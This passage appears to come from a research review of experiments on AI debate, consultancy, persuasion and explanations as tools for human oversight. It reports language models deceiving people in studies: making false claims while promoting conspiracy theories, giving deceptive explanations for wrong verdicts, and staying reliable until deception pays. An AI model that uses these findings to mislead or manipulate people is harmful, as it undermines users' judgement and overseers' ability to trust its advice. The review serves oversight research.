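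The 45 debate participants with a mistaken general belief improved most, from 20% to 44%. This result was not significant by itself (*p* = .163), and even after the debate they did no better than chance.

Carro and colleagues took the true statements from sources such as NASA and wrote the false ones themselves, but no specialist checked them. One statement they count as true is that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs. Some specialists would probably dispute that, since its truth depends on what counts as an organ.

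### Related questions and group votes

If a debate corrects someone's understanding of a topic, they should also do better on related questions. Carro and colleagues tested this with another 89 people, who answered one question, read a debate about it, and then answered a different question on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second. The second figure was not significantly above chance (*p* = 1.0).

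Carro and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the benefit carries over, because final accuracy was within a point of the 57.6% for people asked about the debated question itself. But the confidence interval for that difference runs from −15 to +13 points, so nearly all of the 16-point gain could disappear when the question changes. Participants with the correct general belief did slightly worse on the second question than on the first, although the two questions may not have been equally hard.

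Groups of judges were more accurate than individuals. Carro and colleagues reused answers from people who had read the same debate to form 72 artificial groups of three, and calculated how each group would have voted. When votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (*p* = .028). With equal votes, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Debate raised accuracy by 19.4 points either way, and weighting by confidence added about 3 points both before and after the debate.

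Voting does little to correct a mistake that most of a group's members share. Even with weighted votes, groups in which most members started with the mistaken general belief were right only 44% of the time after debate. Real discussion did not help either. In another of the experiments, people who read a debate and then discussed it in small groups were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after.

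### Can model judges replace people?

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use language models as judges. To use a model in place of people when measuring manipulation, they would need to know that the same arguments mislead both. Similar overall accuracy doesn't establish this, because two judges can make the same number of mistakes on different questions.

In the debates about COVID-19 claims that Rahman and colleagues studied, GPT-4o judged correctly 69.8% of the time and people 70.1%, but they gave the same verdict only 67.9% of the time. Two judges with these accuracies and unrelated mistakes would agree about 58% of the time, so GPT-4o predicted people's verdicts only modestly better than its accuracy alone would imply. In consultancy, where people were most often misled, they agreed 52.2% of the time.

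Rahman and colleagues then gave the model the age, politics, education and COVID-19 beliefs of particular participants. Agreement in consultancy rose to 64.7%, a real improvement. In debate, these personas made the model a better judge of the claims but not a better stand-in for people. Its accuracy rose to as much as 78.5%, but agreement was 66.1%, and at the higher accuracy the model and participants would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. It is hard to say how good a stand-in could be, because two people with similar beliefs would also disagree on some claims. The 67.9% should be compared with how often two such people agree.

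Carro and colleagues found larger differences. Model judges with no assigned belief usually started with high accuracy, presumably because the facts were in their training data. Debate then raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. It appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not quite significant (*p* = .068). The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

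In other runs, Carro and colleagues told models to hold a mistaken general belief, so that the models would resemble the people who started out wrong.

| Judge starting with the mistaken belief | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |

Carro and colleagues instructed the models to answer authentically from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave sufficiently strong reasons. They acknowledge that a model may treat these as conflicting demands, in which case the results partly show how it resolves the conflict. A model told to be wrong about supersonic aircraft also probably still has the correct information, unlike a person who has never learned that they exist, so its failure to change its answer is weak evidence of how persuasive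 the debate would be to that person.

*Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compared models with people on a different task, judging the quality of more than 600 debate speeches. It reports that larger models came close to individual human judgments in some respects but differed substantially from people in their overall judging behaviour.

Model judges are useful for cheap preliminary tests. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues, both people and models did better with debate than with consultancy, so a model could have helped to choose which protocol to test on people. A model might not always help with that choice, because debate did no better than consultancy when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. Estimating how many people an AI would mislead still requires human judges. A researcher who wanted to use a model instead would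 first have to show that it accepts the same false answers as people do when both read the same arguments. Even then, the model might stop matching people if an adviser trained against it, because the adviser could learn to exploit weaknesses that people do not share.

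## Persuasion experiments that assign the AI a true or a false side

Persuasion researchers have tested far more people than debate researchers have, usually with one AI adviser and no opponent. They don't hide a source text from participants, who draw on what they already know while the AI tries to change their minds. In some designs, researchers randomly assign the AI to argue for the truth or for a falsehood.

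Suppose a question has two possible answers and the AI is randomly assigned one to argue for. If 80% of people choose the right answer whichever side the AI takes, its arguments made no difference. If 80% choose it when the AI argues for it and only 20% do when the AI argues against it, people followed the AI's side, and whether that side was true had no effect. Real results fall between these extremes. Random assignment spreads easy questions and gullible people about evenly across the two sides, so a large difference in final answers must come from what the AI argued.

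### A quiz with paid persuaders

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people online, 888 to take a quiz of ten two-option questions and 354 to act as persuaders. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader, and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the persuader had to steer the quiz taker towards either the right or the wrong answer, assigned at random. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the assigned answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

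| | Alone | With Claude | With a paid human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the persuader's answer, true side | – | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Chose the persuader's answer, false side | – | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Accuracy when the persuader argued for the truth | 70.2% | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| Accuracy when the persuader argued for a falsehood | 70.2% | 55.1% | 62.4% |

The first two rows show *compliance*, which is how often quiz takers gave the answer the persuader wanted. Compliance and accuracy don't match exactly because a third of the question pool asked for forecasts, such as whether Tesla's share price would be higher on a certain day. Nobody knew those answers yet, so for these questions the "true" side was the one that fit the recent trend.

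Switching Claude from the true side to the false side lowered participants' accuracy by 27 points, while switching human persuaders lowered it by 16. When Liu and colleagues excluded the 12 questions that more than 90% of people answered correctly on their own, Claude and the human persuaders no longer differed clearly in compliance on the true side (*p* = 0.113), but Claude still got more compliance on the false side (50% to 41%).

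Quiz takers' own knowledge could account for most of the 43-point gap between Claude's compliance rates when arguing for right and wrong answers, so the gap is weak evidence that people could tell its good arguments from its bad ones. For example, one question asked whether the first person on the moon was Neil Armstrong or Lassie Armstrong. A quiz taker who already knew the answer would count as complying when Claude argued for Neil and as resisting when it argued for Lassie, even if they ignored Claude both times. People working alone chose the right answer 70.2% of the time and the wrong one 29.8% of the time, which is a gap of 40 points without any persuader.

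The signal detection formulas given earlier lead to the same conclusion. Sensitivity is about 1.06 both for people working alone and for people advised by Claude. But the bias moved from zero to about −0.40 with Claude's advice, meaning that people became more willing to accept whatever answer Claude gave. These figures are rough because they pool questions of very different difficulty. When the forecasting questions are excluded, sensitivity is about 1.8 with Claude and 1.7 without it, which is still a small difference.

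A follow-up used the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. People scored 75.3% alone, 83.6% when the model argued for the truth and 57.8% when it argued for falsehoods. The loss was about twice the gain, but about three quarters of people's answers were already right without the model. That left far more right answers to overturn than wrong ones to correct, so the difference doesn't prove that falsehoods are more persuasive than truths.

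To allow for this, we can estimate how many people switched among those who disagreed with the persuader at the start. Assuming nobody abandoned an answer the persuader shared, Claude corrected about 41% of the people who would otherwise have been wrong and misled about 22% of those who would otherwise have been right, an advantage of roughly 19 points for the truth. People who were right had often known the answer, while many who were wrong had presumably guessed and so were easier to persuade.

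The reasons for Claude's success are less clear. It wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for human persuaders, and used more words expressing total certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely". Compliance was higher when persuaders used more of these words, and a statistical analysis attributed part of Claude's advantage to them. But DeepSeek used them even more often than Claude and persuaded people less, so they are at best part of the explanation.

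### People who start out unsure

The quiz takers' own knowledge protected many of them. An experimenter can remove that protection by choosing questions on which people are undecided. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. A language model then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief again. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false and 2% as true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

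Costello and colleagues had no control group and relied instead on earlier experiments in which people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated hardly changed their belief.

| Model | Belief after promoting (points) | Belief after debunking (points) | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
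| GPT-4o, told to argue accurately | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

The instructions allowed the models to lie in every row except the third. When lying was allowed, average belief moved toward the assigned side about as far whether the models were promoting or debunking. Gemini was better at debunking and Claude at promoting, so the truth had no consistent advantage. Claude raised belief the most while making about half as many false claims as Gemini or Grok, so the models that lied most were not the most persuasive.

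Participants didn't seem to notice that they were being deceived. In the first experiment, they rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger and its tone as less adversarial than the debunking model's, and their trust in AI rose more with the promoting model. The promoting model's claims may have seemed more interesting because they were less familiar.

In the first experiment, 16% of people in the debunking group moved at least 40 points towards the AI's side, compared with 7% in the promoting group, a difference that the averages don't show. Debunking led some people to drop the theory almost completely, while promotion more often persuaded people that it might have some truth to it. The scale may explain some of this difference. Average belief started at 55, leaving slightly more room to fall than to rise, and nobody who started above 60 could rise by 40 points.

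Debunking also had a larger effect than promotion on what people said they would share publicly. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion willing to share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points. Promotion by Claude or Grok raised it by about 9 points, which was not quite statistically significant. People may need more confidence to endorse a conspiracy theory publicly than to half-believe one. However, the experiment measured only stated intentions, and participants did not publish their posts.

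### Confidence and the truth advantage

Jones and colleagues varied how sure people were before the AI tried to persuade them. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, chosen to be hard enough that people scored about 49%. They rated their confidence in each answer on a scale where 0 meant a pure guess. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. The fifth discussion was the main test, in which the adviser always argued against the participant's first answer.

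Everyone in the test disagreed with the adviser, so nobody could count as persuaded just by already knowing the answer, which matters for the comparison with the quiz. Rahman and colleagues' consultancies on COVID-19 claims, described earlier, allow the same comparison if we look only at sessions where the judge and the adviser started on opposite sides.

| Experiment | First answers that were right | Switched to the truth | Switched to a falsehood |
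|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, least confident answers (GPT-4.5) | about 50%, by design | 76% | 82% |
| Jones and colleagues, highly confident answers (GPT-5) | about 50%, by design | 78% | 63% |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 claims (GPT-4o) | 61% | 75% | 50% |
| Liu and colleagues, quiz (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 70% | about 41% (implied) | about 22% (implied) |

In the first row, average confidence was only 21 out of 100, and the truth had no detectable advantage. In the second row, average confidence was about 90, and the truth had a 15-point advantage that was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.06). The COVID-19 judges and the quiz takers, who often knew something about the questions, gave up right answers less readily than wrong ones.

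Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations from their four experiments and estimate that the truth advantage is about 1 percentage point for people with a confidence of 50 and about 17 points for people with a confidence of 90. The advantage is larger at high confidence mostly because confident people who were right to begin with were harder to persuade. For people who were right, the estimated chance that a false argument would persuade them fell from 82% at a confidence of 50 to 60% at a confidence of 90. For people who were wrong, the estimated chance that a true argument would persuade them fell only from 83% to 77%. The pooled analysis was exploratory, but it fits the conspiracy experiments, whose participants were undecided by design.

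So the three experiments disagree less than they seem to. False arguments are least effective on people who already firmly hold the right answer. When few people hold it firmly, average belief moves toward whichever side the AI was assigned. A compliance rate like the one in the quiz can overstate how persuasive true arguments are, because it includes people who already agreed.

Confidence alone cannot explain the advantage, since people who were confidently wrong changed their minds more easily than people who were confidently right. The arguments seem to matter. In one experiment, some participants saw only the adviser's answer as a hint, with no reasons. On the earlier questions, on which people were also very confident, hints without feedback persuaded them 25% of the time when true and 32% when false, compared with 81% and 48% in conversation. Discussion apparently lets people test a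 claim against what they know, provided they know something relevant.

But people are often confident without good reason. On these questions, 45% of the answers participants gave with a confidence of at least 90 were wrong. People also tend to ask an AI about things they are unsure of, and when participants were unsure, an AI arguing for the true side had almost no advantage over one arguing for the false side.

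### When the AI drops its assigned side

An AI adviser may not argue for the side it is assigned, which can create a truth advantage that has little to do with the listener. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, models gave up their position in 8% of conversations in which they had to defend a falsehood, but in only 1 of 1,467 in which they had to defend the truth. Almost half of these concessions involved a puzzle about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. The model had to argue that the starter would reach half of its day-ten size on day five, when the correct answer is day nine.

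Models conceded in few of the 677 pooled conversations, but removing those conversations made their overall truth advantage no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.053), although the link with confidence became stronger. It isn't obvious that these conversations should be removed, because a model may concede when the participant has argued well, and removing that conversation excludes a success for the listener.

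In the conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments for whichever side it was assigned. Debunking stayed about as effective as before, but the effect of promoting a conspiracy theory fell by more than half, from 11.9 points to 4.6. Part of that drop came from the roughly 15% of promoting conversations in which the model didn't really argue for the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. In the rest, promotion kept about 64% of its earlier effect.

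A model can promote a falsehood with mostly true statements by leaving out context or placing facts side by side so that they suggest a false conclusion. Costello and colleagues looked at the conversations in which the model promoted a theory, keeping only the quarter where its claims were most accurate. Belief in the theory still rose in each of the first three experiments, by 5 to 12 points.

Even without an instruction to be accurate, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 argued against the theory it was told to promote in 62.5% of conversations and declined to help in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average across all conversations. This average is the relevant figure for a company deciding whether to deploy GPT-5.2, since it includes the effect of the model's refusals. But it is weak evidence of whether people can resist a false argument, because most participants never heard one.

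Human advisers also find some sides harder to argue than others. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues that compared GPT-5 with human advisers, the human advisers were participants who had already answered the questions themselves. When they had to argue against their own first answer, they succeeded 74% of the time when arguing for the truth and 26% when arguing for a falsehood. When they argued for their own answer, the figures were 56% and 43%. Some of the truth advantage among human advisers may therefore come from people being bad at defending things they don't believe.

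In these experiments, the true side was also the side the language model would normally have taken if asked a neutral question. The results therefore cannot show whether the truth is easier to argue for or whether a model argues better for its own usual answer. Including questions that the model gets wrong would help separate these two explanations.

### Feedback and the adviser's track record

People could protect themselves from a bad adviser by noticing that it is often wrong. To test this, Jones and colleagues had a "helpful" adviser argue for the right answer on each of the first four questions, and an "unhelpful" one argue for the wrong answer on each. Only some participants were told the correct answer after each conversation.

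In the experiment that randomly assigned feedback, the fifth question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer regardless of its record. The percentages below therefore show how often participants gave up a correct answer.

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
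| Always right ("helpful") | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong ("unhelpful") | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, people did not clearly distinguish between the two advisers, and the 10-point difference in favour of the unhelpful one could easily be chance (*p* = 0.351). With feedback, they learned to distrust the adviser that had always been wrong and to trust the one that had always been right, which then misled two thirds of them about something they had been almost certain of. Feedback about past answers protects people from a consistently bad adviser, but it can make them more vulnerable to one that is reliable until deceiving them is useful.

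Participants who were unsure of their first answers often followed even an adviser with a terrible record. In an earlier experiment with feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of people on the question they knew least about. They rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so they followed it despite noticing the problem. They were also no better at identifying the cause, giving nearly equal ratings to the explanations that it had made mistakes (5.7) and that it had instructions to mislead them (5.9). This is one more reason not to rely on asking people whether an AI has manipulated them.

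Quiz takers seemed to become warier of Claude during the quiz. Their compliance fell by about 1.6 points with each question when Claude argued for wrong answers, but did not clearly fall when it argued for right ones. Liu and colleagues also found that compliance dropped after a quiz taker had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it. Quiz takers could tell for themselves that Claude was wrong on questions like the name of Darwin's ship. A disagreement gave them much less reason to blame Claude on the physics and probability puzzles, where nearly half of people's most confident answers were wrong.

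A correction can also come after people have been misled. Costello and colleagues told participants in the promoting group that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation then rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. This is encouraging, but the researchers had arranged the deception, so they knew exactly what to correct and could do it immediately. People misled outside an experiment may never receive a correction.

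### Political opinions and the question of error

The largest persuasion experiments mostly concern politics, where there may be no right answer to assign. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average rating between people a model had tried to persuade and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

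A model simply told to be as persuasive as it could moved opinion by about 8.3 points. The researchers then tried to increase this effect.

| Change to the model or conversation | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | about 1.6 |
| Telling the model to emphasize facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply, open-source models | 2.3 |
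| Choosing the most persuasive reply, leading companies' models | 0.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |

The researchers trained a *reward model* on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn, the main model produced at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model was used to select the most persuasive one. This raised the effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as that of a much larger commercial model, so a persuader doesn't need access to the most powerful systems.

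Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point of persuasion on average. The amount of information mattered more. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When told to emphasize facts, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions.

Many of those claims were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and report that where their methods made models more persuasive, they also made them systematically less accurate. One possible reason is that a model pushed to supply more evidence runs out of good evidence and invents some. The inaccuracy would then be a side effect of supplying more evidence rather than the source of the persuasion. That would fit the conspiracy experiments, where the most effective promoter told fewer lies than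 its rivals.

Some of the influence lasted. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

Jones and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, both with Hackenburg as first author, in which language models influenced political opinions as effectively as expert political consultants and expert debaters.

None of this shows that anyone reached a mistaken conclusion. Suppose a model raises someone's agreement with a statement in favour of higher fuel taxes from 40 to 50. The control group shows that the model caused the change, but without a reference verdict, nobody can say whether it brought the person closer to or further from what they would think if they were well informed. An experiment in which models argued for both sides would still show only that opinion can move both ways.

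Measuring the accuracy of the model's claims instead can mislead in both directions. In the conspiracy experiments, mostly accurate claims led people towards a false belief. When Jones and colleagues had human advisers argue for true answers, the advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, such as the claim that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. Someone persuaded by such a statement would have reached the right answer for a bad reason.

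To measure error in political opinions, researchers would need better-informed judgments to compare them with. These could come from people randomly assigned to study briefing books like those Lau and Redlawsk gave to voters.

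## Misleading explanations and the ability to tell good advice from bad

Much AI advice consists of a recommendation and a few reasons for it. A person can accept or override the recommendation, and the reasons can help them notice a mistake. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked people to check the claim that Charles Evans Hughes, an American judge, died in Massachusetts but was buried in New York. GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, called the claim false, but explained that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. One participant overruled the model after noticing that its explanation supported the claim.

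Explanations can also make a mistake look well informed. Another claim ranked Joe Torre third among baseball managers by number of wins, but he ranks fifth. When Si and colleagues had the model argue for the claim, it cited Wikipedia as the source of the ranking, and some participants believed it. The explanation didn't contradict itself, so readers could catch the error only if they knew the correct ranking or looked it up.

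Many researchers expected explanations mostly to help, and several experiments seemed to confirm this. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI systems in those experiments were far more accurate than the people. In one experiment, people working alone classified reviews as genuine or deceptive with 51% accuracy, the AI with 87%, and people with the AI's help with about 75%. People could have reached 87% by accepting every prediction, so the improvement doesn't show that explanations helped them judge the predictions.

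Bansal and colleagues instead chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as its users. Their 1,626 participants judged the sentiment of beer or book reviews, or answered the law school admission questions mentioned earlier. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve results compared with showing only the AI's confidence in each recommendation. Explanations often made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

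### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that people in such experiments had little reason to use the explanations, because checking one took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, checking an explanation of an answer about a passage meant reading the passage, whereas accepting the answer took no effort.

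In a simplified version of this argument, checking is worthwhile only if

*e* × *c* × *L* > *k*.

Here *e* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *c* is the chance that a check exposes the error, *L* is the loss from an error, and *k* is the cost of checking. Suppose an AI is wrong a quarter of the time, a check exposes 40% of its errors, and each error costs $10. A check then saves $1 on average, which may justify a minute's work but not an hour's. If the AI is wrong only once in 50 answers, the average saving falls to 8 cents. People therefore have less reason to check a system as it becomes more reliable, although each remaining error costs just as much.

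An explanation helps if it lowers *k* or raises *c*, for example by pointing to the one sentence the answer depends on. A fluent explanation that offers nothing to check does neither, and may also lead people to underestimate *e*.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people who looked for the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong suggestions equally often with and without explanations. In harder mazes, explanations reduced this *overreliance*, and the reduction was larger when the explanations were easier to check. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

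So overreliance is not inevitable, but mazes are a favourable case because anyone can test a proposed route by following it to the end. A layperson has no equally simple way to test an explanation of a rule of evidence.

### Explanations compared with sources

Si and colleagues compared explanations with the sources behind them. Eighty crowd workers, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write claims that will fool other players. One group saw only the claims, and the other four had different kinds of help. GPT-3.5 based its explanations on ten paragraphs that a search system had retrieved from Wikipedia, and it gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

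| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| GPT-3.5's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Paragraphs, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | −0.65 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | −0.23 |

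The last two columns use the signal detection formulas given earlier. A participant counts as accepting GPT-3.5's verdict if they gave the same answer, even in the groups that never saw the verdict. These figures are rough because each group had only 16 people.

Overall, people scored 74% with explanations and 73% with paragraphs, compared with 59% with neither. With explanations, they also spent about one minute on each claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, people did worse than people with no help. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they don't seem to have become suspicious.

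Sensitivity was only somewhat lower with explanations than with paragraphs. Bias differed more, because people who read explanations accepted more of GPT-3.5's answers, both right and wrong.

At these rates, people given explanations score higher than people given paragraphs whenever the model is right more than about 70% of the time. Current models would probably be right much more often than that on claims like these. An organization that looked only at average accuracy would then choose explanations, even if people still accepted 65% of the model's wrong answers.

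### Explanations of true and false headlines

An AI's wrong verdict can mislead people even without an explanation. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tests what an explanation adds. In the study, 589 Americans rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI's verdict and could revise their answer. About half of the participants saw only the label "true" or "false", and the rest also saw an explanation. In both groups, about half of the verdicts were wrong.

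GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, wrote the explanations by completing the phrases "This is true because" and "This is false because". Danry and colleagues then selected 28 headlines, each with an honest explanation for the right verdict and a deceptive one for the wrong verdict. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), an earlier version of the study, includes a false headline stating that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation described a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh.

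A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, apparently compared with a correct label, and a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32 points. For true headlines, Danry and colleagues report coefficients of −1.72 for the label and −0.72 for the explanation. If these are differences from the effects on false headlines, as is common in this kind of analysis, the wrong label lowered belief in true headlines by about 1.0 point and the explanation lowered it by about another 0.4. In either case, adding a deceptive explanation to a wrong label misled people more than the label alone.

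Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did, a comparison they had not planned. They measured how far each rating moved, in either direction. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation but can move down three after a deceptive one. If most first ratings were already closer to the correct end of the scale, deceptive explanations had more room to change them, even if their arguments were no better.

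The type of error in an explanation also mattered. Danry and colleagues called an explanation *logically valid* if its truth would guarantee the truth of the verdict. For false headlines, belief was 0.35 points lower after invalid deceptive explanations than after valid ones (*p* = 0.02). There was no clear difference for true headlines. Some people may have noticed that the reasons didn't support the verdict. This is fairly easy to check because it requires no outside knowledge, but the check wouldn't catch a valid argument based on invented facts.

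This evidence is suggestive at best. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations belonged to different headlines, and the headlines with invalid explanations may have been less believable to begin with. The analysis also treats ratings as independent even though each person gave 20, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

Danry and colleagues suggest teaching people to spot invalid arguments. However, participants who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not clearly better protected from deceptive explanations. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation. But they rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so the explanation itself may have made them feel well informed.

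The 2024 version also describes a group of about 600 people who rated trivia, though its main results concern only the headlines. One trivia example treats the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black as true, and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange, so anyone persuaded by that explanation moved away from the reference verdict by becoming more accurate.

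Experiments with newer models support part of this picture. The conspiracy experiments confirm that detailed arguments for falsehoods can persuade people, but they do not show that such arguments work better than arguments for the truth. Jones and colleagues compared bare hints with full conversations, and their results suggest that reasons can also improve discernment, at least among confident people. This differs from what Bansal and colleagues found, perhaps because people in a conversation can question the reasons.

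### An AI that is usually right

In most of the debate and persuasion experiments, the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. But outside the laboratory, people often consult an AI because they expect it to be right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that the AI was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and chose questions on which it was right 75% of the time.

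In a preliminary experiment, 192 participants each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They answered on their own, questioned GPT-3.5, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the answers the model gave when asked directly.

The participants in the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, by contrast, had outperformed their model. *Confirmation Bias* (2026), the peer-reviewed version of Recchia and colleagues' study, reanalyses those conversations. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy works only as long as people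 know things the model doesn't. The difference in message counts is weak evidence for this explanation, because hard questions may lead both to longer conversations and to more errors. The pattern also didn't appear on the reading questions.

For the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 British freelancers and paid them at least $17.50 per question. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks, on the same subjects but with surgery as the medical topic. For each question, participants went through four steps:

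1. They gave a probability for each of the two answers.
2. They read an answer by GPT-4, with its reasoning, and revised their probabilities.
3. They spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using other AI systems.
4. They gave their final probabilities.

Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. One suggestion, for a Lojban translation, was to look up the exact meaning of the verb in each option.

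The research questions did not improve accuracy. Participants scored 73% with them and 74% without them. In the first of two waves of participants, accuracy was slightly lower with the questions (72% against 74%, *p* = 0.027). This difference disappeared in the second wave, where participants earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The second wave also had only 39 people and different instructions, so the bonus may not be why the difference disappeared.

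Specialists later reviewed the research questions for the 12 problems that GPT-4 had got wrong and judged that only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Participants with the research questions were no better at resisting GPT-4 when it was wrong, and they moved less towards its answer when it was right.

Participants also failed to find most of the errors through online research. On average, they became more confident in GPT-4's answer afterward, even when the answer was wrong. One participant who found nothing to contradict a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

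Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. But some increase in confidence would have been reasonable. Suppose a participant starts with a 75% probability that GPT-4 is right. If it is wrong, 20 minutes of research has a 40% chance of exposing the error, and if it is right, the research never turns up a contradiction. If the participant finds no contradiction, their probability that GPT-4 is right should rise to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6), or about 83%. The same increase is reasonable when GPT-4 is wrong but the research misses the error, because the participant can't tell the two cases apart. To establish bias, an experimenter would have to show that confidence rose by more than the research justified.

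The result is discouraging for oversight whatever the explanation, though the explanation matters for choosing a remedy. A comparison group of ten people, who did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers, also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Research alone, research after seeing GPT-4's answer, and accepting every answer would therefore all have given average scores between 73% and 75%. This comparison is rough because the ten were not part of the random assignment.

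### Remedies for overreliance

In the experiment by Si and colleagues, showing people explanations for both sides raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% when GPT-3.5's single explanation would have been wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when that explanation would have been right. Sensitivity hardly changed (0.74 and 0.76), so people seem to have become less ready to accept the model's answer without becoming much better at judging it.

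The preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues gives somewhat more encouraging evidence. Half of its participants read arguments for both answers before questioning the model. They were more accurate than the other half when the model's answer was wrong, and Recchia and colleagues found no comparable loss of accuracy when it was right. But this result was exploratory, and the arguments did not significantly increase the overall gain in accuracy from questioning the model.

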